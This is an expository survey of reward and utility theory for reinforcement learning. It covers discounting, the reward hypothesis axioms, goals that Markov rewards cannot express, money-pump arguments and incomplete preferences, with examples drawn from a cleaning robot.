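In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied how to translate goals into discounted rewards without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. The goals were written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always avoid obstacles and eventually reach the target". They proved that discounted rewards cannot capture all such goals, even when the reward can depend on a finite memory of the past. They also proved that, for goals of reaching something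 or never doing something, no such translation guarantees that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for the goal.

An agent can still learn to reach a goal without discounting, but with a weaker guarantee. A very rare transition may lead to the goal, and the agent does not know how rare the rarest transition is. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues therefore works in stages. At stage $k$ it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least $1/2^k$, and it searches for a policy within $1/2^k$ of the best, with a failure probability of at most $1/2^k$.

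Eventually the guess is low enough and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, the algorithm therefore produces only best policies. Nobody can calculate that stage in advance without knowing the environment, whereas with a continuous utility function the number of samples has a known bound.

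### Splitting a utility function into increments

It would be natural to blame these failures on the sum, but adding up numbers over time excludes very little by itself. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, note that any utility function on finite histories can be turned into a sum. The reward for a step $t$ that follows history $h$ is the change in utility that the step brings:

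$$r(t; h) = u(h \text{ followed by } t) - u(h).$$

In the sum of these changes, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The sum equals the final utility minus the utility of the empty history.

For example, suppose the caretaker scores a run by its longest unbroken streak of tidy steps. This looks like a judgement about the run as a whole.

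| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percept | tidy | tidy | messy | tidy | tidy | tidy |
| Longest streak so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Increment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The increments add up to 3, as they should. The percept "tidy" adds 1 at step 6 and nothing at step 5, because only step 6 breaks the record. To compute the increments, the robot must remember its record and its current streak. Other utility functions may require it to remember everything, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may then be unable to compute its own reward.

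An infinite history has no final utility for the increments to add up to. If the utility function is continuous, the lowest utility still possible after each finite history can take its place. Wyeth and Hutter use this quantity to evaluate histories that may break off. Call it $\ell(h)$. It can never fall as the history grows, because each step only rules out possible continuations, and by continuity it approaches the utility of the complete history. Therefore

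$$\tilde u(h_\infty) = \ell(\text{empty}) + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big[\ell(h_t) - \ell(h_{t-1})\big].$$

For the robot that earns 1 per "tidy", the worst continuation is an endless mess, which earns nothing more. The lowest possible utility is therefore what the robot has already earned, and the increments are the original discounted terms.

The same method works for the lost ring. The lowest possible utility is 0 until the ring is found and 1 from then on, so the only nonzero increment is a 1 at the time step when it is found. An undiscounted sum can therefore express this goal, which a discounted sum distorts.

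Some utility functions can't be written as a sum of increments over time steps. Suppose the caretaker wants the floor to be tidy infinitely often, and gives every history where this happens a utility of 1 and every other history 0. Suppose also that some set of increments always added up to this utility. If the robot keeps observing "tidy", the running total must eventually pass 2/3, because an endless run of "tidy" has utility 1. If it then keeps observing "messy", the total must eventually drop below 1/3, because a history that stays messy from that point on has utility 0. Repeating these two phases forever produces a history with infinitely many tidy steps, so its utility is 1. But its running total drops below 1/3 infinitely often, so the increments can't add up to 1.

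### Where the restriction lies

The standard assumption is restrictive because per-step utilities must stay between 0 and 1 while a fixed $\gamma$ shrinks them. With a discount factor of 0.9, finding the ring at step 50 would need a utility of about 175 to cancel the discount. Tětek and colleagues note that per-step utilities may grow over time if they grow more slowly than the discount shrinks them. If the limit on utility rises by 5% per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the designer can move the growth into the discount factor, which becomes $0.9 \times 1.05 = 0.945$, and the utilities are bounded again. The reward for the ring grows exactly as fast as the discount shrinks it, so this adjustment would bring the discount factor to 1.

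A fixed $\gamma$ also excludes some continuous utility functions. Suppose step $t$ has weight $1/(t(t+1))$. These weights add up to 1, and those after step $n$ add up to $1/(n+1)$. After 100 steps, about 1% of the total is still undecided, compared with 0.003% for $\gamma = 0.9$. Rescaling doesn't remove this difference, because $\gamma^n$ eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $1/(n+1)$. Continuity requires the influence of the future to fade, and the standard assumption also requires it to fade exponentially.

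The restriction disappears for runs of a fixed length, because the per-step utility can be 0 until the last step and then equal the score for the whole run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sum can then produce any ranking of runs that a utility function can express.

Much of reinforcement learning adds the Markov condition, under which the reward depends only on the latest step. This rules out the longest streak, because the same "tidy" earns different amounts at different times. It also rules out a milder example in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) of a diner who prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same thing two nights running. Without the Markov condition, pizza can earn 1 on the first night and 0.7 on the second.

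### Why the discount is exponential

Hibbard allows any weights that have a finite sum. The usual argument for choosing $\gamma^{t-1}$ in particular is that it prevents an agent from changing its mind for no reason.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which people change their minds. Many people would rather have \$50 in three years and three weeks than \$20 in three years, but would take \$20 now over \$50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay, produces this pattern. If the delay is in weeks and the multiple is 1, \$50 in three weeks is worth $50/4 = 12.5$, less than \$20 now. Adding three years, or 156 weeks, to both delays makes the \$50 worth $50/160$, or about 0.31, and the \$20 worth $20/157$, or about 0.13. A person who discounts this way therefore prefers the \$50 at first and switches to the \$20 as the date approaches,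 without learning anything new. Under exponential discounting, the three extra years multiply both values by the same number, so the order stays the same.

To find out which discounts avoid such reversals, Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use different weights at different ages. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to step $t$. The weights are time-consistent if, in every environment, the same policies are best whichever step's weights one uses. They prove that this holds exactly when

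$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a positive number that doesn't depend on $t$. The agent may rescale all its weights as it ages, but it may not change their proportions. If the proportion between two steps did change, someone could offer the agent a smaller reward at the earlier step or a larger one at the later step, with the sizes chosen so that the agent would prefer one at first and the other later.

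Suppose the weights also depend only on the delay. Then the weight that the agent at step 2 gives to step $t+1$ must equal $d^1_t$, the weight that it gave to step $t$ at step 1. By the theorem, that weight is also $\alpha_2 d^1_{t+1}$. So $d^1_{t+1} = d^1_t / \alpha_2$. Each weight is the same fraction of the one before, which is exponential discounting with $\gamma = 1/\alpha_2$. Robert Strotz proved the corresponding result for continuous time in 1955.

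Time-inconsistent discounting can leave an agent with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward once, at a time of its choosing. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next one always finds a larger reward at the next step, so it waits forever. An exponential discounter with $\gamma = 0.9$ collects at step 3, where the discounted reward $0.9^{t-1} \times t/(t+1)$ is highest.

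An inconsistent agent may foresee its own changes of mind, like a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning. Lattimore and Hutter model such an agent as a game between its present and future selves, but the game can have several solutions. For example, the two-step agent might plan to collect at odd steps and get 1/2, or at even steps and get 2/3. If the weights are consistent, all the selves want the same thing, so this problem doesn't arise.

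Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from inconsistency by the sum of the differences between each step's weights and the next step's, so small inconsistencies do little damage. Rounding errors are harmless, and so is cutting off an exponential discount at a distant enough horizon. This matters in practice because programs often look a fixed number of steps ahead, as the agent in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) does. Chess programs do too, and it rarely hurts their play, presumably because in few games can a player keep gaining slightly more by waiting.

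Time consistency singles out exponential discounting only if the weights depend on the delay alone. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the exponential form as the only consistent one, but if the weights depend on the date, any fixed list of them is consistent, including $1/(t(t+1))$. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) argues that economists chose exponential discounting because it was tractable and that it does not follow from rationality. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the model in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

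### The neglected future

Exponential discounting makes an agent consistent over time, but the agent can still be short-sighted. Suppose the robot can use a harsh chemical that keeps the floor perfectly tidy for $n$ steps and then ruins it permanently, so every later step earns 0. Ordinary cleaning earns 0.8 per step forever. The chemical is worth $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$, so the robot uses it whenever $1 - \gamma^n > 0.8$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 16 perfect steps are enough to outweigh the permanent damage. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 161. The robot never comes to wish it had chosen differently, because the relative weights it gives to the steps never change.

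One defence of discounting treats it as the risk that the agent stops running. If the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, the chance of reaching step $t$ is $\gamma^{t-1}$, and the discounted sum is the expected undiscounted total. The value of $\gamma$ is then a factual claim about how long the agent will last, and $\gamma = 0.9$ implies an average of ten steps. But if the caretaker cares about the floor and the floor will outlast the robot, the end of the robot's run is no reason to ignore what happens to the floor afterwards.

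Tětek and colleagues give two other reasons for discounting: growing uncertainty about the future and the difficulty of comparing infinite totals. The first is weak in this setting, because the agent already accounts for uncertainty when it takes an expectation over its beliefs, so discounting as well counts it twice. The second is stronger, since without some limit a robot that earns 0.8 per step and one that earns 1 both reach an infinite total. Tětek and colleagues concede that discounting conflicts with the long-termist view that the distant future matters greatly. They think other ways of adding up value would suit long-term goals better but are not yet well developed.

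Neglecting distant rewards also affects learning. Hutter points out that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. If $\gamma$ is fixed, an agent choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts may settle permanently on the worse machine, because testing the other one means giving up some reward now for a benefit that lies mostly beyond the agent's effective horizon.

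Weights of $1/(t(t+1))$ help here because they give the agent an effective horizon of $k$ steps at step $k$, so it becomes more far-sighted as it ages. Hutter compares this to people, who at age $k$ seldom plan more than about $k$ years ahead. However, the agent is still short-sighted in its early steps. With these weights, the robot accepts the chemical if it gives more than $4k$ perfect steps. That threshold is 400 steps at step 100 but only four at step 1, so a young robot could ruin the floor long before it became far-sighted.

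### Finite horizons and averages

The simplest way to avoid discounting is to give the run a last step $m$ and count every step up to it equally. This is consistent and keeps the total finite. But the designer must know $m$ in advance, and the total gives the robot no reward for the floor's condition after that step. Moving the horizon forward with the agent removes the last step but produces the agent that waits forever.

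| Weights | Time-consistent? | Effective horizon at step $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal up to a fixed last step | Yes | Half the remaining steps |
| Equal for the next $H$ steps | No | About $H/2$ |
| Exponential, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Yes | 7 steps |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | Yes | $k$ steps |

Average reward is the mean utility per step over the first $m$ steps, as $m$ grows without limit. Always cleaning averages 0.8, and the chemical averages 0 however long it works, so the robot does not use it. For steady behaviour, multiplying the discounted value by $1-\gamma$ gives the average, so the discounted value of 8 becomes 0.8. Hutter proves that the average and the discounted value, scaled in this way, converge to the same limit whenever both converge, for any environment and any non-increasing weights with a finite sum.

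The average can also express goals that discounting distorts. If the robot receives a reward of 0 at each step until it finds the ring and 1 at each step afterwards, its long-run average is 1 when it eventually finds the ring and 0 when it never does. The expected average is therefore the probability of success, and delay doesn't reduce it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) extends this to all goals in linear temporal logic, using rewards under which every policy with the highest expected average also has the highest probability of achieving the goal.

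A drawback is that no finite stretch of time affects the long-run average. A robot that wastes its first million steps has the same average as one that starts work at once. The average may also not exist. In Hutter's example, rewards alternate between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, each run twice as long as the last, so the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

Bowling and colleagues remove some of this indifference by preferring one policy to another if its expected total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. A policy with a higher average always wins, and between two policies with the same average, the one that gains a lasting lead wins. The robot that wasted a million steps never catches up, so it loses. The rule doesn't rank two policies whose totals keep overtaking each other. It also doesn't help the agent whose reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 while it waits,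 because whatever step that agent chooses, collecting one step later would have given it a higher total.

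## When preferences over histories amount to a sum of rewards

Sums, discounts and averages all require numbers already assigned to the steps, but the caretaker has only preferences between the ways a run might go. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that rewards can capture any such preferences. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues set out to find the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

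### Four axioms

A lottery assigns probabilities to finite histories. If $A$ and $B$ are lotteries, $pA + (1-p)B$ is the lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. We write $A \succsim B$ when the caretaker likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, $A \succ B$ when the preference is strict, and $A \sim B$ when the caretaker is indifferent. In a given environment, a policy produces a lottery, so someone who can rank lotteries can also rank policies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern based their theory on four axioms about rankings of lotteries.

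Completeness means that for every pair $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$, or $B \succsim A$, or both. Suppose one run leaves a spotless floor and a scratched table, and another leaves a dusty floor and an undamaged table. The caretaker may prefer either run or find them equally good, but cannot treat them as incomparable.

Under Transitivity, if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. A caretaker who prefers a polished floor to a swept one, and a swept floor to a dusty one, must prefer polished to dusty.

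Independence concerns chance events that the choice doesn't affect. For any lottery $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{exactly when} \quad pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C.$$

Suppose the caretaker prefers mopping to sweeping, and then learns that a power cut may stop the robot from doing either. The choice matters only if the power stays on, and in that case it is the same choice as before. So the risk of a power cut should not change the caretaker's preference.

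Continuity requires that if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some probability $p$. Let $A$ be a spotless floor, $B$ a dusty floor and $C$ a broken lamp. At some level of risk to the lamp, gambling on a spotless floor is exactly as good as having a dusty floor for certain. A caretaker who refuses any risk to the lamp, however small, violates this axiom, because they rank runs by the lamp first and use the floor only to break ties. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping Continuity leads to utilities with several dimensions, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory of reinforcement learning with rewards of this kind.

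The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ represents them, with the utility of a lottery equal to the expected utility of its histories:

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i).$$

If we assign utility 1 to the spotless floor and 0 to the broken lamp, the break-even points determine the other utilities. If the caretaker would trade a guaranteed dusty floor for a 90% chance of a spotless one and a 10% chance of a broken lamp, but would refuse any lower chance of a spotless floor, then the dusty floor has utility 0.9.

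The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as it is for a temperature scale. Utilities of 10, 100 and 110 would represent the same preferences as 0, 0.9 and 1. The theorem allows $u$ to be changed only by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, which preserves the ratios between differences in utility. On either scale, the step from a broken lamp to a dusty floor is nine times as large as the step from a dusty floor to a spotless one.

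The theorem therefore derives two of the five commitments from preferences: a utility function on histories and an expectation. It does not involve time. Splitting $u$ into increments, as in the previous section, gives a reward for each step, but making that reward Markov, so that it depends only on the latest step, requires another axiom.

### The fifth axiom

Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with an extra step $t$ at the front. In the robot's case, $t$ is one action with its percept. The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires the extra step to shrink every difference between continuations by the same factor $\gamma(t)$, a number from 0 to 1:

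$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

An axiom about preferences should not mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues move the negative terms to the other side and divide by $1 + \gamma(t)$. Each side is then the utility of a lottery, and the axiom becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A.$$

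The axiom is easiest to picture when $\gamma(t) = 1$. A fair coin decides between a good run and a bad run, and the caretaker must add one extra step before one of them. The axiom requires the caretaker to be indifferent between delaying the good run and delaying the bad one, because the extra step is equally likely to happen either way.

The Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each possible step such that the empty history has utility 0 and

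$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The proof is mostly substitution. Let $r(t)$ be the utility of the one-step history $t$. Applying the axiom with $A = h$ and $B$ the empty history, then multiplying out, gives $u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t) \times 0 = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, which is the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, then $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A) = r(t)$ for every $A$, and equating the left-hand sides for $A$ and $B$ gives the axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also published a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

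Applying the formula repeatedly to three steps gives

$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3).$$

With a constant $\gamma$, this is the discounted sum from the previous section, which becomes a plain total when $\gamma = 1$. A step with $\gamma(t) = 0$ ends the task because rewards after it don't count.

Someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can recover both functions from a few comparisons. The formula gives $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,r(t)$, so

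$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(t \cdot t)}{u(t)} - 1.$$

If one tidy step is worth 1 and two are worth 1.9, the discount is 0.9. Repeating a step worth 0 still gives 0, so finding the discount from such a step would take a different comparison. The robot has four action-percept pairs, so the caretaker would have to place only nine short histories on a common scale: the four pairs, each pair twice in a row, and the empty history.

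The resulting reward is unique up to scale, but adding a constant to it can change the preferences. If a messy step is worse than no step, its reward is negative. Raising every reward by the same amount to bring this one to 0 would make long runs look better compared with short ones. The standard assumption that per-step utilities lie between 0 and 1 is harmless here only when all runs have the same length, or when they are endless and the discount is constant.

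### How much the past may matter

The caretaker who can tolerate one messy step but not two in a row violates the fifth axiom. A single step is worth 1 to this caretaker, whether it is messy or tidy. Two messy steps are worth 1 in total, while a messy step followed by a tidy one is worth 2. Putting a messy step first therefore changes the difference in value between a messy and a tidy step from 0 to 1, which no multiplier can do.

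Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state the underlying idea more simply. Their memorylessness axiom requires that

$$A \succsim B \iff t \cdot A \succsim t \cdot B,$$

so a step at the front never changes the order of what follows. The order determines utility up to scale and zero point. The utilities of continuations after $t$ must therefore be the original utilities multiplied by some positive number $m(t)$, plus some constant $r(t)$. This again gives a reward and a multiplier for each step. The multiplier may exceed 1, in which case a step makes the future matter more. Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom amounts to memorylessness once $\gamma(t)$ may exceed 1, although a discount of exactly 0 needs separate treatment because it erases every preference about what comes next.

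To get a plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, additivity. Suppose the caretaker would accept a worse outcome if a coin lands heads in return for a better one on tails. Under additivity, whether the caretaker accepts this trade can't depend on which steps came before the outcome on tails. The past then affects neither how the caretaker ranks continuations nor the size of the differences between them, so every multiplier is 1.

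None of these conditions requires the same discount after every step, and Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues against requiring it. In the main example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the agent can jump down a level but never climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and these four routes give the low path $-30$ and the middle path $-20$, which reverses their order. Every other fixed discount below 1 also fails, even though the original utilities don't look irrational.

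For a simpler case, suppose the caretaker scraps the robot with probability 0.5 after a messy step and 0.1 after a tidy one. The rest of the run is then weighted by 0.5 after a messy step and 0.9 after a tidy one, so a single $\gamma$ can't represent both. This discount doesn't produce the changes of mind that hyperbolic discounting does, because it depends on what has happened and not on how near the reward is.

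Pitis derives a variable discount from seven axioms. The first four are essentially those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the others cover actions that never come up, consistency between plans and later choices, and a mild form of impatience. The axioms apply to prospects, which are pairs of a starting state and a policy. Pitis avoids ranking bare histories because a history records only what happened. If the robot drives along the edge of the stairs and doesn't fall, it is unclear from the history alone whether to judge the lucky result or the risk.

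Pitis also proves that some fixed discount and reward give the correct utility for the best policy from every state. For other policies, they can give the wrong utility. This may not matter to a designer who only wants to find the best policy, but anyone who uses the discounted sum to measure an imperfect agent's performance needs correct values for the other policies too.

Later papers adjust the same axioms. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) replaces the fifth axiom with a version with one fixed discount. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a reward and a variable discount but applies Independence only to chance events outside the agent. This allows an agent to value keeping its own actions random, which many learning algorithms encourage.

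### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of goal that no Markov reward can express. The "steady state" example has two rooms and two actions. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left room and action 1 in the right room. But an agent that starts in the left room and takes action 2 there never reaches the right room, so a policy that takes action 2 in both rooms produces exactly the same histories.

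This goal violates an assumption that Bowling and colleagues make before stating their axioms. They assume that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the histories those policies produce. Making the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, since the two policies produce the same histories and so earn the same rewards. A designer might still have a good reason to care about the right room, such as a small chance that someone will carry the robot there. Then the environment should include that chance, and a reward could distinguish the policies.

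In the "entailment" example, a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two rooms. After action 1 in the left room, action 2 is better in the right room, and vice versa. The first step reverses the order of the continuations, which would require a negative discount, so the goal violates the fifth axiom. A history-dependent reward solves this problem because it can be 1 when the agent's next action differs from the one it took in the left room.

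*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for such preferences. The axioms still require completeness, transitivity and agreement between present and future selves, but allow attitudes to time and risk to depend on the whole history.

A constrained objective causes more trouble. Designers often want to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above some limit. For instance, a self-driving taxi might save time as long as its average safety score stays acceptable. Bowling and colleagues use an example in which an agent chooses L or R twice:

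| History | Main reward | Side reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent should maximise the expected main reward, provided that the expected side reward is at least 0. Let $A$ be an even chance of RL or RR, and let $B$ be LL for certain. $A$ has an expected main reward of 0.5 and an expected side reward of 0, so it meets the constraint. $B$ has a side reward of $-1$ and doesn't, so $A \succ B$. When each is mixed equally with RR, the mixture with $A$ has an expected main reward of 0.25. The mixture with $B$ has an expected main reward of 0.5 and an expected side reward of 0, so it also meets the constraint and is now preferred. This reversal violates Independence.

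The objective violates Continuity as well. Let $B'$ be an even chance of LR or RR, which meets the constraint with a main reward of 0. Then $A \succ B' \succ \text{LL}$. Any mixture of $A$ with a little LL breaks the constraint and is worse than $B'$, while $A$ without any LL is better than $B'$, so there is no break-even point. (Bowling and colleagues use RR in place of LL here, but RR meets the constraint, so the example needs a history that doesn't.)

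No history-dependent reward can express this goal, because the constraint applies to an average over runs and a reward applies to one run at a time. The usual substitute adds the side reward to the main one with a weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1/2, LL and RL score highest, and both break the constraint. If $\lambda$ is above 1/2, RR scores highest, and its main reward is 0. If $\lambda$ is 1/2, LL, RL and RR all score 0.5, so the sum does not favor the permitted mixture over a forbidden history.

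The last example is a variance-averse agent, whose objective is the mean of its total reward minus $c$ times the variance. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between an action that gives 0 and one that gives 1. If it always chooses the 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is always 1. The second plan scores higher when $c > 2$, and the agent must remember its first reward to carry it out.

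Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth axiom and recommend giving the agent a memory of the first reward. That works in this environment, because a reward of 1 for a total of exactly 1 makes the same plan best. But the objective also violates Independence. When $c = 3$, a certain total of 1 scores 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75, so the agent prefers the certain total. Mixing each option equally with a certain total of 2 changes the scores to 0.75 and about 1.19, which reverses the preference.

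The variance-averse agent's preferences are memoryless. A known reward at the start raises the mean by a fixed amount and leaves the variance unchanged, so it never changes how the agent ranks what follows. The failure therefore comes from violating Independence, and adding memory cannot produce a reward that ranks every lottery as this objective does. The objective is also odd because it ranks a certain 1 above a gamble that pays at least 1 and possibly 2.

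Risk aversion is compatible with the first four axioms. If utility is the square root of the total, a certain 1 is better than an even chance of 0 or 2, because the expected utilities are 1 and 0.71. This utility function violates only the fifth axiom, and it can still be written as a sum of rewards if the reward depends on the history, with 1 for the first unit and 0.41 for the second.

### What an agent loses by violating the axioms

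Experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people regularly violate the theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that people can have rational goals and still pursue them badly. This defends the axioms as a description of goals, but gives no reason why goals should satisfy them.

The usual explanation is that violations leave the agent worse off by its own standards. The argument for Transitivity is an old one that philosophers call the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers wax A to wax B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent for each improvement. It starts with A and pays to switch to C, then to B, then back to A. It now has the wax it started with and is three cents poorer.

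Violating Independence leads to a different kind of loss. The variance-averse agent with $c = 3$ plans to take the opposite of its first reward, for a score of 1. Once the first reward arrives, no uncertainty remains, and the agent prefers a total of 2 to a total of 1. So it abandons its plan and always takes the 1, a policy it scored at 0.75 before it started. If it foresees this, it will give up as much as 0.25 in reward to lock in its later choice.

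The constrained agent has the same problem. If a coin gives it RR on heads, it plans to choose LL on tails, because the two together meet the constraint. But once the coin has landed tails, LL alone breaks the constraint. Bowling and colleagues rule this out with an axiom they call sequential consistency, under which the ranking of two continuations may not change when the history before them becomes certain. They argue that this axiom is much harder to reject than Independence, which implies it.

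The constrained agent can defend itself by making its plan before the toss and sticking to it. The constraint then holds on average, as its designer intended, and the agent pays nothing. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Whether resolute choice is reasonable also matters for Completeness, the most disputed of the four axioms.

### Gaps in preferences

*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. An agent may have no preference between two options without being indifferent. Suppose the caretaker can keep either an antique clock or a box of family letters, and prefers neither. If the caretaker were indifferent, adding a dollar to the clock would make them prefer the clock. If they still have no preference, they have a preferential gap.

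The money pump for Completeness involves two choices. First, the caretaker can keep the clock or give it up for a second choice, between the letters and the same clock without its key. The caretaker doesn't prefer the clock to the letters, and so may give it up. The caretaker also doesn't prefer the letters to the clock without its key, and so may end up with the clock without its key. This is strictly worse than keeping the original clock. The caretaker's preferences allow this sequence but don't require it.

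In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley used this point to argue that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which state that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers on AI risk had often appealed to such theorems to argue that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bettor can be made to lose for certain, constrain the agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences from the start.

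Thornley then gives a rule that protects an agent with gaps: the agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it turned down earlier. After giving up the clock, the caretaker must take the letters rather than the damaged clock. The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if they are transitive and the agent knows what choices are coming. To see why, suppose the rule forbids $X$ because $X$ is worse than an earlier option $A$, and the only other option, $Y$, is worse than $X$. By transitivity, $Y$ is also worse than $A$, so an agent that looked ahead would never have given up $A$ to choose between $X$ and $Y$.

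An earlier rule from the researcher John Wentworth does less well. It has the agent trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has, which blocks the pump above. But suppose the agent has the clock, and someone offers to swap the letters for it, and then to swap the clock and a dollar for the letters. The agent refuses the first trade and misses the dollar.

Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, objects that Thornley's rule is backward-looking. When the caretaker chooses between the letters and the damaged clock, the undamaged clock is no longer available, so it gives no reason to reject the damaged one. On this view, a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley answers that the question about AI is what advanced agents will do, and that an agent with a good memory could easily follow the rule. The rule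 is also not unusual in the formal setting of histories and policies, since a policy takes the whole history as its input. Gustafsson's objection is stronger as a claim about what agents have reason to do than as a prediction of what they will do.

Another objection is that the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. After giving up the clock for the letters, the agent behaves as though it prefers the letters to the damaged clock. Thornley accepts this, but notes that the agent would have to turn down a wide range of options before its behaviour looked complete, which might take a very long time or never happen. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the claim that no coherence theorems exist and supplied a small one: an agent that sets a price on every switch and cannot be money-pumped has no cycles in its preferences. But setting a price on every switch already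 assumes completeness, and Shah shares Thornley's doubts about that axiom.

### Several utility functions in place of one

Without Completeness, a set of utility functions can replace a single one. The agent prefers $A$ to $B$ when every function in the set assigns $A$ a higher utility, and leaves the two unranked when the functions order them differently. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, derives a representation of this kind in which the utility of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* derives one for a setting modelled on quantum theory, where the set of functions may be infinite.

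Having several aims creates gaps in an agent's preferences only when the agent has no settled way of trading one aim against another. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who wants both apples and oranges but can still rank every basket of the two.

Suppose the caretaker has two utility functions, one for tidiness and one for the safety of the furniture. Change $X$ adds 3 to tidiness and takes 1 from safety, while change $Y$ takes 1 from tidiness and adds 3 to safety. The caretaker prefers neither change to the present arrangement, because each lowers one of the utilities. But a fair coin toss between them adds an expected 1 to both, so the caretaker prefers the toss to the present arrangement.

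The caretaker wants the gamble without wanting either of its outcomes, which may seem strange. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, introduces an axiom that rules this out by requiring that if one lottery is better than another, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lederman proves that, with enough outcomes, an agent with incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this axiom and Independence. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine a related principle, under which an agent should prefer a gamble that gives it better chances of a good outcome. When some outcomes are incomparable, it is no longer obvious what "better chances" means.

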